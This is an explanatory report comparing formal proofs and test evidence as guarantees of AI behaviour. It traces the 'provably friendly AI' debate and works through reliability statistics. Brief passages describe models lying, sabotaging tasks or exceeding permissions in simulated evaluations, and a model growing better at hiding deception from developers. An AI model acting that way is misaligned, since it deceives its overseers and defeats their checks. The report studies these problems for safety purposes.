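# Formal Proof and Empirical Prediction as Guarantees of an AI System's Behaviour

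## The question and the notions it needs

Formal proof and empirical prediction are two ways to support a claim that an AI system will behave well. A proof is a derivation of the good behaviour from stated assumptions about the system, while a prediction is an inference from how the system behaved when people tried it. The difference matters most when the system will face conditions that nobody has observed. What would justify saying in advance that it will behave well under those conditions?

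Engineers face a mild version of this question with every machine they build. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* uses a toaster as the easy case. Its designers planned for bread, so toasting bread is safe, but a cloth in the slot may catch fire because they didn't anticipate it. The designers of a nuclear reactor anticipate more, including failing valves and cores heating up, and build the plant so that these events do no great harm. This method is not enough for an AI that works across thousands of contexts, including some that no human has ever encountered.

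The argument over whether to ask for formal proof or empirical prediction grew out of writing on Friendly AI between about 2001 and 2013. It has come back with Guaranteed Safe AI, a group of proposals for proving AI systems safe relative to an explicit model of the world, and with the safety cases that some AI developers now write. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use.

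### Friendly AI, the intelligence explosion and superintelligence

"Friendly AI" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals and choices are good for humanity and stay so as it grows more capable. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) first defined it by conduct: an AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals is Friendly if its actions benefit humans and do not harm them. Because this definition covers every AI above that threshold, however capable, Yudkowsky ruled out safety methods that work only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) emphasized motives instead, and called for benevolent ones that remain stable while the AI improves itself, either by changing its own code or by building its successor. Both are usually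 called self-modification.

The idea that such improvement could run away comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who thought that human survival depended on building an "ultraintelligent" machine early (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965). Good's basic argument, as Chalmers sets it out in *The Singularity*, is that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed every human at such work could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an intelligence explosion. Many writers call this explosion, and the transformed world after it, the singularity. Vernor Vinge, whose essay *The coming technological singularity* did much to popularize the term, considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to it and would not have counted fast technical progress alone.

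The intelligence explosion is a conjecture. Yudkowsky and his co-authors thought it would probably be fast, but they also noted that the easiest improvements come first and each later one may take more effort, which could slow it down. How much it would slow is an empirical question that Good's argument does not settle.

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual work. The term is now most closely associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, uses it for the end point of the intelligence explosion. Superintelligence complicates the choice between proof and prediction because any test run before one exists has to be run on a different system.

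### Specification, proof, model and prediction

A specification states exactly what a system must or must not do. For ordinary software, it usually consists of a precondition, which limits the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output. Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles (2013) stress in *Specification and Proof of Programs with Frama-C* that if an input violates the precondition, the specification guarantees nothing about what happens next.

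A formal proof is a chain of steps from stated axioms to a conclusion, where a fixed rule licenses each step. Since the rules are fixed, a program can go through the chain and confirm it mechanically. That program is a proof checker. (What exactly someone would have to prove about an AI before calling it "provably" friendly is disputed, and the next section takes that up.)

Both proofs and predictions need a world model, which is a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings. Machine-learning researchers also use the phrase for a network's learned internal picture of its environment, but here it means the description that a proof or prediction relies on, whatever its source. A model can leave out too much to be useful. Blanchard (2020), in *Introduction to C program proof with Frama-C and its WP plugin*, gives the example of a stopwatch described only by its states (stopped,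 paused, running) and the buttons that lead from one to another. That description isn't enough to determine whether the elapsed time keeps changing in the stopped state, because it omits how the program updates the time.

Testing a system means running it on a chosen input and comparing what it does with what it should do. The tested conditions are the range of inputs, options and capabilities under which people have observed the system. An empirical prediction is a claim about its future behaviour, based on those observations and made with a degree of confidence.

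In this report, a "guarantee" is a claim that a system will meet its specification over a stated range of conditions, with grounds someone could reasonably act on. Both formal proof and empirical prediction can provide such grounds, though neither quite provides the certainty that the word suggests in everyday use. A proof supports the claim that the machine will always meet the specification if it matches the model. A prediction supports a claim about how likely the system is to meet the specification under conditions sufficiently like the tested ones.

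### A worked example: the absolute value

Consider a function that takes a 32-bit whole number and returns its absolute value:

```
int absolute(int x) {
    if (x < 0) return -x;
    else return x;
}
```

The specification is that the result is never negative. Most people would look at the code for a few seconds and declare it correct.

It is wrong for one input. A 32-bit number is a row of 32 binary digits, so there are 2^32 of them, or 4,294,967,296. The standard scheme for machine arithmetic, two's complement, gives half of these rows to the negative numbers. Zero has to come out of the other half. The range therefore runs from −2,147,483,648 up to only 2,147,483,647, and the lowest number has no positive partner. To negate a number, the processor flips every bit and adds one, which for the lowest number goes like this:

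```
10000000 00000000 00000000 00000000    the number −2,147,483,648
01111111 11111111 11111111 11111111    every bit flipped
10000000 00000000 00000000 00000000    one added
```

The function hands back the number it received, still negative. This is how a widely used programming language really behaves. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a record of a change to Java's standard library, describes it as "surprising, but true", and the remedy there was a second absolute-value function that stops with an error on this input. (In C the language standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, which is worse.)

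**Testing it.** Suppose a tester draws a million inputs at random, each equally likely. The chance that at least one of them is the bad input is

1 − (1 − 1/2^32)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.00023,

or about 0.02%. In other words, more than 99.9% of testers who did this would see a million passes and no failures. It would take about three billion random tests to have an even chance of finding the fault.

The figure depends on how the tester chooses inputs. A programmer who has seen this fault before will try the lowest number first and find the fault in one test. But that relies on prior knowledge, and Blanchard remarks that the uses testers fail to expect are generally the most dangerous. The bad input does occur in practice. Error Prone, a program that scans Java code for mistakes, has a warning called *MathAbsoluteNegative* for programmers who take the absolute value of a random number to make it positive,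 because they will very occasionally get a negative number back.

We could also test all 4.3 billion inputs. A modern computer can do that quickly, and for this function on this machine the result would be as good as a proof. But a function of two such numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second.

The proof over ordinary integers has two cases. If x is zero or more, the function returns x, which is not negative. If x is less than zero, the function returns −x, which is greater than zero. Every integer x falls into one of these cases, so the result is never negative.

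Each step is valid and a proof checker would accept the whole proof, but the conclusion is false for the machine. The step from "x is less than zero" to "−x is greater than zero" always holds for the unbounded integers of school arithmetic, but it has exactly one exception in 32-bit arithmetic.

A proof over machine integers must also show that −x fits into 32 bits, which requires x to be greater than −2,147,483,648. Neither the code nor the specification guarantees this, so the proof cannot be completed, and the condition left unproved identifies the bad input.

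Blanchard runs nearly this experiment with Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. With overflow left unchecked, the tool proves the specification. When Blanchard switches on the checks for runtime errors, it can no longer prove that −x stays within range. Frama-C's provers report only that they could not reach a result, which may be because the property is false or because they lacked information or time. A person then has to work out the reason, as Kosmatov and colleagues do when they trace the same failure to the lowest integer. Some tools give more information. *Your first verified function*, part of CppVerify's documentation, describes a verifier that rejects the function and reports the number that makes it fail.

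The usual repair is to add a precondition that x must be greater than the lowest integer. Frama-C then proves everything, but whoever calls the function must never pass that number, and someone has to prove that too. Blanchard gives the example of a program that calls the function first with the forbidden number and then with an unknown one. Frama-C flags the first call but accepts the second, although the second may also break the precondition. This happens because the tool assumes after the first call that the precondition held, which is false, and any conclusion follows from a false assumption.

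The specification is also too weak, because a function that always returns 7 never returns a negative number and so provably satisfies it. Kosmatov and colleagues give an exercise with the same weakness. The program should return the larger of two numbers, but the specification requires only that the result be at least as large as each, so a program that always returns the largest number the machine can hold satisfies it. Blanchard sorts bugs into breaches of the programming language's rules, breaches of the specification, and specifications that do not express what their author wanted. The proofs in the tutorial rule out the first two kinds but not the third.

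The million passed tests show how the real program behaved on a real chip, including any effects nobody thought to model, but they cover only a million of more than four billion possible inputs. A proof covers every input, but only within the model used to write it. Even experts can miss faults that neither method covers. Bloch (2006) reports in *Extra, Extra* that a textbook search program, which its author had proved correct and tested, contained an overflow fault that went unnoticed for two decades.

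### Trained networks

A programmer wrote each line of the absolute-value function for a reason, and a reader who suspects the minus sign is wrong can inspect it. Most of the AI systems now at issue are neural networks, which differ from written code in a way that affects both kinds of guarantee.

A neural network turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions, with some simple non-linear steps between. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them or more. Developers write the fairly short program that does this arithmetic, but a training program sets the weights, starting from more or less random values. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps an enormous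 number of times. What the network does in a given situation depends on the final weights, which nobody chose individually.

There is therefore no line of code to inspect. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose algorithm for judging mortgage applications never sees the applicants' race but still turns down black applicants at a higher rate. An auditor may discover that the algorithm uses addresses as a stand-in for race if it is a decision tree, but finding the reason may be nearly impossible if it is a complicated neural network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out from a network's weights how it arrives at its outputs, have since made progress. But the essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* still describes AI systems as "black boxes" that perform well on tasks, though people can say little about how they do it.

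Once training stops, the weights are fixed and the network is a definite function, so theorems can be proved about it. The larger obstacle is specifying what to prove. It is easy to state that the result is never negative, because the result is a number that the function returns. But whether the system harms people depends on what happens in the world after it acts, so a proof that it does not harm them needs a model of the world as well as of the network. Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that good behaviour for a general AI can be described simply in terms of its actions, just as there is no compact description of all the ways people earn a living.

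In practice developers rely on tests, which they call evaluations. An evaluator runs the model on a set of tasks or prompts, scores the answers by program, by human judgement or with another model, and reports a rate. Evaluators often run each prompt several times, since the same prompt can produce different answers. Some evaluations measure abilities, including dangerous ones such as breaking into computer systems. In others, known as red-teaming, people or other models search for prompts that make the system misbehave. Developers also place models in simulated workplaces, with tools and some freedom of action, and watch whether they lie, sabotage the task or exceed their permissions. Outside evaluators sometimes get access before release. The developer then publishes some of the results in a document that accompanies the model, and keeps monitoring the model in use.

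This sort of evidence is good enough for many products. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* draws a comparison with car safety, where a test crash gives a pretty good indication of a real one and the occasional mistake ends in a recall. The comparison holds as long as the test resembles the use. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those it later meets. A network's behaviour under such a shift can be hard to foresee, because training shaped its weights only through the examples it contained. The essay also describes a difficulty that cars do not have. If developers change the training and then catch a model deceiving them less often, they cannot tell from the count of incidents whether the model has become more honest or better at not getting caught.

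## What it means to call an AI's friendliness provable

People have used the phrase "provably friendly AI" for at least four claims. They may mean that someone has proved the world will turn out well once the AI is running, or has proved how the AI chooses its actions. They may mean that the AI proves, before each change to its own code, that the change leaves its goals intact. Or they may only mean that the designers know why their design works. Much of the argument over whether to demand a proof has been between people who had different claims in mind.

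Suppose a country puts an AI in charge of its medicine supply. The AI reads medical data, forms beliefs about what each drug does, scores every available action by how much it expects patients to benefit, and takes the highest-scoring one. It can also rewrite its own code.

### The four claims

An *outcome theorem* would prove that the patients end up better off in every course of events that a world model allows after someone switches the AI on. The model would have to describe the AI, the drugs, the patients' bodies and anyone who might interfere, and the theorem would also need a mathematical definition of "better off". A single course of events that the model allows and that leaves the patients worse off would refute the theorem. If the proof is valid and real patients still come to harm, the theorem still holds within the model, but either the definition was wrong or the model was, as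 in the absolute-value example.

A *decision theorem* is about what goes on inside the computer. For the medicine AI it would look like this:

```
For every sequence of data h that the AI could receive:
  if the hardware works as designed,
  then the action the AI takes after h is the one with the
  highest expected benefit to patients, according to the
  beliefs that the AI forms from h.
```

The theorem covers every possible input, but not the chosen drug's effects on patients. It assumes working hardware and requires exact definitions of "expected benefit to patients" and of the procedure by which the AI forms its beliefs. To refute the theorem, a critic would have to find an input on which the AI, running on working hardware, takes an action that it scored below another one, so patients dying from the chosen drug would not refute it.

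A *preservation theorem* states that, after a particular change to an AI, the new version will score actions by the same standard as the old one. The AI must find a proof of this before it makes the change, and if it can't, it leaves its code alone. The designers therefore claim that every change the AI ever adopts will preserve the standard, assuming that the hardware works and that the axioms behind the proofs do not contradict one another. An adopted change that altered the standard would refute this claim.

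A preservation theorem does not require the standard it preserves to be a good one. If the AI had started out scoring drugs by the manufacturer's profit, it could prove that each later version would do so too. Friendliness can be proved only by induction. The designers have to show that the first version is friendly, and the AI proves that each change preserves this, so all the later versions are friendly too.

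In the loose sense, an AI is provably friendly if its designers know why it will work. The claim applies only under the conditions their explanation covers, which usually have no exact boundary, and it assumes that the explanation is right. It doesn't require a formal derivation or even high confidence. One supporter of Friendly AI research, arguing online with Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote that a plan would qualify if its makers *knew* it had a 1% chance of success, because most plans provide no grounds for estimating their chances. The writer thought it would be strange to stop at 1%, since people who understood a design that well could probably go on to be more than 99% sure of it. A claim in the loose sense fails if the AI does something that the designers' explanation rules out, or if the designers turn out to have had only a hunch.

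### What Yudkowsky wrote

Yudkowsky's early essay *Knowability of FAI* ("FAI" is short for Friendly AI) contains the clearest statement of a decision theorem. Yudkowsky proposed to prove that if the transistors in a chip behave as they should, the AI running on the chip "will always try to be Friendly". The word "try" is deliberate, because the theorem would cover only events inside the chip. Proving it requires defining the complete criterion by which the AI chooses among its actions. For Yudkowsky, this includes how the AI learns a model of reality from experience and how it identifies the things in that model that its goals are about. Yudkowsky said explicitly that the proof would give no certainty about the world outside, because cosmic rays could hit the transistors at exactly the wrong moment and overwrite the program with an evil one.

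In most of the other passages where Yudkowsky used "provable" or "provably", he was writing about self-modification. Luke Muehlhauser collected them in a long footnote to *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, known until 2013 as the Singularity Institute). Muehlhauser ran MIRI at the time, and Yudkowsky worked there. The earliest passage is from a September 2005 message to a mailing list. Yudkowsky wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct by itself within the age of the universe, but that a machine can verify the whole proof if people choose the intermediate results. He hoped that an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician could make "provably correct rewrites" of its own code in the same way.

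Yudkowsky valued these proofs because, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, which matters for an AI that will change itself many times. He did not value them for being certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent. In December 2008 he described programmers who create a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", and he called this the only way he could see to hit a narrow enough target. Both passages are about preservation theorems, although "noncatastrophic" describes them loosely, because catastrophes happen in the outside world.

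In a post from October 2008, Yudkowsky used the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it, and a reader could take it to mean any of the four claims. Muehlhauser, the head of Yudkowsky's institute, reported in 2013 that he could not find Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably friendly" anywhere. He guessed that if Yudkowsky had used it, he meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, which would give people more confidence in the AI. A reader then sent in the passages from 2005 and 2008, and Muehlhauser added them a year later. They mostly support his guess, but they also show how outsiders could have understood the phrase differently.

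By then MIRI's staff were trying to avoid the phrase "provably friendly", because many people took it to promise a 100% guarantee. Muehlhauser compared it with "provably secure" in cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was at least as hard as factoring a certain large number, which means finding the primes that multiply to give it. Everyone assumes that factoring large numbers is hard, but nobody has proved it. Rabin's proof therefore showed that the system was secure if factoring is hard, and people who called such systems "provably secure" were leaving out that condition. Muehlhauser thought that no AI could be provably friendly in the strongest sense either, since the specification or the proof might contain a mistake.

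He did not give up on proof, however. Muehlhauser summarised MIRI's message as saying that a Friendly AI might work if its makers have proved it correct, and definitely won't if they haven't. That message leaves open how much of the system the proof has to cover. Muehlhauser did not expect anyone to verify an entire AI, and suggested that verifying a top layer that controls the rest might be enough.

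Yudkowsky drew the same line in October 2013, in a discussion that appears in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He and Muehlhauser were debating with the donor adviser Holden Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Yudkowsky explained that the theorems would be about the AI's reasoning processes "and not about the environment". The usual formal logic works well for transistors but badly for the outside world, which the AI is uncertain about and has to reason about with probabilities. So the designers would prove that the AI revises its probabilities correctly as evidence comes in, or at least approximates the correct revision, since the exact calculation is intractable. They would not prove that its resulting beliefs are true.

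Yudkowsky didn't ask for certainty. When Steinhardt suggested that he distrusted statistical guarantees in general, Yudkowsky answered that he would happily take a 99.999% chance of success, and that this is what having a Friendly AI would look like. But he didn't believe statistical testing could get anyone even to 90%.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea" and the replies to it

Many people learned of the doctrine from one of its critics, Ben Goertzel, who was building an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the breadth of human ability. He had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute and still advised it. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that the institute's leaders and followers believed that working toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" would very probably end the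 human race.

Goertzel acknowledged that this was his own wording, put together from things he had heard and read, and that he had never found the full argument written down. It is therefore second-hand evidence of what the institute believed, though he knew the institute well. Several commenters on his blog had also recently said that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounts to killing everybody, so at least some of the institute's sympathizers did hold the view he described.

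He complained that people rarely made clear what "provably" meant, and offered his own reading, that the AI's safety follows from mathematical arguments together with assumptions that some responsible party believes reasonable. A proof in this sense is an outcome theorem with its conditions stated. Some of his objections apply only to an outcome theorem, such as his objection that no formal proof can rule out that aliens are watching us and will swoop down and eat us once we reach an IQ of 333. Other objections apply to a decision theorem too. He noted that physicists may revise the laws of physics on which the proof depends, which would undermine a decision theorem's assumption about the hardware, and that nobody knows how to reduce "safety" to a mathematically precise goal.

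Readers objected online that Goertzel had misunderstood Yudkowsky's aim. One thought Yudkowsky mainly wanted to delay building an AI until people understood morality and human values well enough. The reader compared this to debugging, where a programmer can either patch the line where a program seems to go wrong or work out how the program functions and find the conceptual mistake behind the fault. On this account, Yudkowsky wanted the second approach, and Goertzel mistook it for a demand to prove correctness. When someone cited the December 2008 passage as a counterexample, the reply was that it describes an AI proving to itself that a change will preserve its values, not designers proving that the AI is harmless.

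This is a fair account of Yudkowsky's texts, but it is less fair to Goertzel. After setting aside his worries about physics and definitions, Goertzel asked whether anyone could prove in advance that an AGI "would never veer too far from its initial goal". Such a proof would be very close to a preservation theorem, and he doubted it was possible for reasons separate from those worries. The one design he knew that might allow it, his own GOLEM, needs far too much computing power to be practical. He also suspected that any AGI running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

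Unpredictability is a weaker objection than it looks, because a programmer who usually can't predict a chess program's next move can still prove that every move will be legal. It is much harder to know whether anyone can prove something similar about the goal of a system that learns and rewrites itself, and Goertzel may be right about that. He was certainly right about how strong the institute's demand for proof was. The replies corrected him on what the institute wanted proved, but three years later its successor still said that a Friendly AI would definitely fail without a proof.

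### The "No" of 2025

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On the book's website they answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They do not want humanity to wait for a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good. They think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because we might be wrong about how the real world works.

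The rowhammer attack shows how a proof about a program can fail on a real computer. Suppose someone has proved, from the circuit diagram and the theory of transistors, that a program cannot change the second of three neighbouring memory cells. An attacker's program can still change it without writing to it, by rapidly rewriting the first and third cells, which disturbs the second electromagnetically. The proof doesn't rule this out because it describes ideal transistors rather than the real ones in the computer.

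Yudkowsky had not changed his mind about outcome theorems, and anyone who had read his earlier writing would have expected the "No". *Knowability of FAI* already denied that anyone could prove an AI would be Friendly in the real world. Its cosmic rays example, like the rowhammer attack, shows that transistors may not behave as the proof assumes. The 2005 message denied that proofs are certain, and in 2013 he was content with 99.999%.

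There is also some evidence that MIRI's position has changed. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even if society could prove mathematically that things will go well, doing so probably wouldn't be worth it, and that they approve of justified risks. In the earlier Open Philanthropy transcript, Yudkowsky seemed less willing to accept leftover risk. He argued that anyone who could get a superintelligence to a 90% chance of working could very likely reach 99.99999%, and should. More importantly, the 2025 answer omits MIRI's old position that an AI without a proof definitely won't work, and it doesn't mention proofs about self-modification.

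The kind of AI under discussion had changed in the meantime. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined programmers who understood intelligence deeply and built a mind directly, so it made sense to ask them for theorems about its parts. By 2025 he and Soares were writing about companies that *grow* an AI, which ends up with drives only loosely related to what its operators intended. If such a system chooses actions by a different criterion from the intended one, nobody can prove that it follows the intended one.

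The "No" is a clarification about outcome theorems. It neither repeats nor withdraws the older view that a sound design would need proofs about its decisions and its changes to itself, so it does not show whether the two of them still hold that view. Their public argument has clearly changed and now rests on a prediction that present methods will fail. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where it would be odd to complain about the seatbelts.

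Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) have since taken up the demand for proof. In *Provably safe systems*, they propose building AGIs that provably satisfy requirements specified by humans, and argue that this is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AGI. How much they would have to prove depends on the requirement. A proof that "the program never sends a message without a valid password" would resemble a decision theorem, because the requirement is about a computation, while proving that "no human comes to harm" would take an outcome theorem.

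### Good aims and a false belief

The four claims differ most clearly when an AI has good goals but is wrong about the facts. Suppose the designers of the medicine AI have proved their decision theorem, and the AI must choose between two drugs for the same disease. Based on year-long trials, it expects the new drug to save 900 lives and the old one to save 600, so it orders the new one. But the new drug destroys the liver after five years and eventually kills 2,000 more people than it saves. The table shows whether each claim holds in this case, with an ordinary test record in the last row for comparison.

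| Standard | Is this AI provably friendly? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome theorem | No | The patients are worse off. Any proof that they would be better off relied on a false assumption about the drug. |
| Decision theorem | Yes | Given its beliefs, the AI took the action with the highest expected benefit to patients. |
| Preservation theorem | Only if the first version counts as friendly | Later versions use the same standard. They will order the drug too, until their beliefs change. |
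| Loose sense | It depends on the designers | If they knew how often the AI would be wrong about delayed harms and had good reason to accept that, yes. If they took its beliefs for granted, no. |
| Friendly in every condition tried | Nothing is proved, but the AI passes | No trial ran long enough for the damage to appear. |

Whether the "yes" for the decision theorem is absurd, as some readers will find it, depends on which of Yudkowsky's definitions they use. Under the 2001 definition, which was based on conduct, an AI that kills 2,000 more people than it saves is not Friendly, whatever its designers have proved about its choices. The 2010 paper emphasized stable benevolent motives, which this AI may well have.

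The designers can narrow the gap by making the theorem cover more. The criterion in *Knowability of FAI* includes how the AI learns, so they could require its beliefs to follow from its data by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. An AI that misread its trial results would then fail to meet the specification, but one that read them correctly and had no data about the fifth year would still meet it and would still order the drug.

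In 2013 Amodei asked Yudkowsky why he wasn't worried about this kind of error, since an AI trained in a virtual world might come out with fundamental misapprehensions about how the real one works. In the Open Philanthropy transcript, Yudkowsky replies that drastic errors either get corrected as the AI takes in evidence or leave it too broken to threaten anyone. If an AI believes that things fall upward, "reality bites back". A wrong goal doesn't get corrected this way, because no observation conflicts with it. Muehlhauser raised an exception, an AI whose way of learning cannot represent some true hypothesis, and Yudkowsky granted that there are some exotic cases like that.

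The reply is convincing for mistakes that quickly hinder the AI, but less so for the liver drug. That mistake shows up only after five years, when the patients have already taken the drug. An AI can also be badly wrong about one subject and competent at everything else, so a mistake like this wouldn't make it harmless. Yudkowsky was ranking dangers, and he may have ranked them correctly. But the decision theorem doesn't make the AI's beliefs true, and somebody still has to learn what the drug does by observing the people who take it.

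### How each claim differs from a clean test record

Now suppose that nobody has proved anything, and that testers report the medicine AI was friendly in every condition they tried.

The testers' report and an outcome theorem are both about what happens to the patients. They differ in the same way as the tests and the proof in the absolute-value example. The testers saw real patients but only a few possible futures, while the theorem would cover every future its model allows.

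A decision theorem and a test record describe different things, and neither implies the other. The liver drug example shows that the theorem can be true while patients die. Conversely, an AI that scores drugs by the manufacturer's profit will pass every test in which the most profitable drug is also the best one, even though the theorem about patients' benefit is false of it.

When the AI rewrites itself, the existing test results apply to the old version. The testers can repeat the tests, or they can argue that the new version is similar enough for the results to still hold. A preservation theorem would help with that argument. But if the testers test only the first version, however thoroughly, and rely on proofs after that, the proofs will preserve the standard by which the AI scores its actions without the tests having established what that standard is. The AI could therefore go on scoring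 its actions by profit.

The loose sense has the most in common with testing, because designers usually learn why something works by trying it out. Goertzel wanted researchers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics and thinking by experiment until a solid theory emerged. Humanity would then decide together what to build next. With such a theory, designers would know why an AI behaves well and what to expect of it in conditions they hadn't tried, which is what his critics wanted when they spoke of understanding the system before building it. They disagreed with him about whether building early AGIs was a safe way to get the theory. Goertzel thought a sudden intelligence explosion very unlikely until some AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, so researchers would have time to learn from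 the early systems. His critics thought one of those systems might improve itself out of control first.

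## What a run of passed tests establishes

The testers of the medicine AI reported that it behaved well in every condition they tried. To see the most such a report can establish, suppose they drew each test at random from the situations in which doctors will use the system, and that no test affected another. Suppose also that they would have noticed any failure and that nobody changed the system afterwards. A run of passes then sets an upper limit on how often the system fails.

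A run of passed tests is strong evidence about a system's behaviour. The testers don't need to know how the system works, so the method applies as well to a neural network with billions of weights as to a simple machine. Testing also covers anything a proof's model might leave out, provided it occurs as often in testing as in use.

### The ceiling after n passes

Say the system fails any given test with probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run of passes would take remarkable luck. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p for which the chance of such a run is below one in twenty. The largest value left is the one for which

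(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the upper bound at 95% confidence. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

After 5 passed tests, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. A system that fails 45% of the time would still pass all five tests about once in twenty attempts. The shortcut would give 60%, which is too rough for so few tests. After 10,000 passed tests, the bound is 0.03%.

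After a million passes, the upper bound on the failure rate is three in a million. If people then use the system a billion times a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at only hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions daily. A thousand passes would allow up to three million failures per billion uses.

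These figures are ceilings, not estimates. The true number of failures could be zero, and the passes alone give no way to tell.

### What the tester believed beforehand

The "95%" means that a tester who uses this method repeatedly will set the ceiling below the true failure rate at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular system's rate has a 95% probability of lying below the ceiling. To calculate that probability, the tester needs Bayes' rule and therefore a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before any test.

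If every failure rate from 0 to 100% starts out equally likely, five passes make it 95% probable that the rate is below 39%, close to the 45% above. After 10,000 passes, the two methods give nearly the same bound.

Other priors can give very different answers. Suppose two engineers watch the same 10,000 tests pass, and both began with even odds that the system was perfect. The first thought a flawed system would fail about once in a thousand uses. Such a system would almost never pass 10,000 tests, so this engineer is now more than 99.99% sure that the system is perfect. The second thought a flawed system would fail about once in a million uses. Such a system would pass 10,000 tests 99% of the time, so this engineer's confidence has risen only to a little over 50.2%.

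Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out the Bayesian version for running time instead of separate tests. They assumed a constant failure rate, and described the observer's prior by a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

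((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

For an observer who starts with no relevant beliefs, the probability that a system will run for another t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without failure, is t₀ / (t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a thousand hours without failure give even odds of another thousand. To have even odds of a billion more, the observer must first see the system run for a billion hours without failure.

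A strong prior can make up for a short test only if the prior already comes close to meeting the requirement. In one of their examples, the system must have even odds of lasting a million hours, and the testers have only a thousand hours. If a is 1, the median time to the next failure is b before the test and b + t₀ after it, so b has to be 999,000. The testers must therefore have believed in a median of 999,000 hours before they started, and the test raised it by a tenth of a percent.

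Engineers in other fields often have good grounds for a strong prior. They can build a beam stronger than it needs to be, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this kind of continuity. The absolute-value function, for example, fails on one number but works on the numbers next to it. Past success with the same development method helps less than one might hope. If eight out of eight products have met the requirement, and the observer began with no view of the method, the probability that the ninth will meet it is 90%, assuming it is relevantly like the others.

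### One failure in a billion hours

Safety engineers often quote a limit of one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours for systems on civil airliners. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this to 0.05, as before, gives t ≈ 3/λ. Demonstrating the limit by testing would therefore take 3 × 10^9 failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous running on one machine.

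*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined whether anything could shorten such a test. It used a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a whole ten-hour flight. A single machine that just met this requirement would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing once. Running ten machines at once, about as many as testers of such expensive systems can afford, would cut the average wait for a failure to 114,000 years, and running 10,000 would cut it to 114 years.

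Testers can instead repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They assumed that each program would keep improving at its own rate until it met the requirement, and calculated how long testers would need to find the last bug. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because the faults that cause the most failures appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

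Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail on the same run only about three times in 10^12. But Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard enough that different programmers get them wrong.

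Testing can't establish the independence either. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as a sign of independence would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low. A developer who has one AI model check another's work and multiplies their error rates relies on the same assumption.

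AI developers have an advantage over the makers of flight computers because they can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies would complete 3 × 10^9 hours of testing in about four months. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers could demonstrate very low failure rates for a system that rarely receives inputs and can be tested quickly. But they noted that each answer must be checked, which often takes much longer than producing it. Testing an AI is therefore likely to be limited more by the supply of realistic test situations and trustworthy judgements of the results than by machine time.

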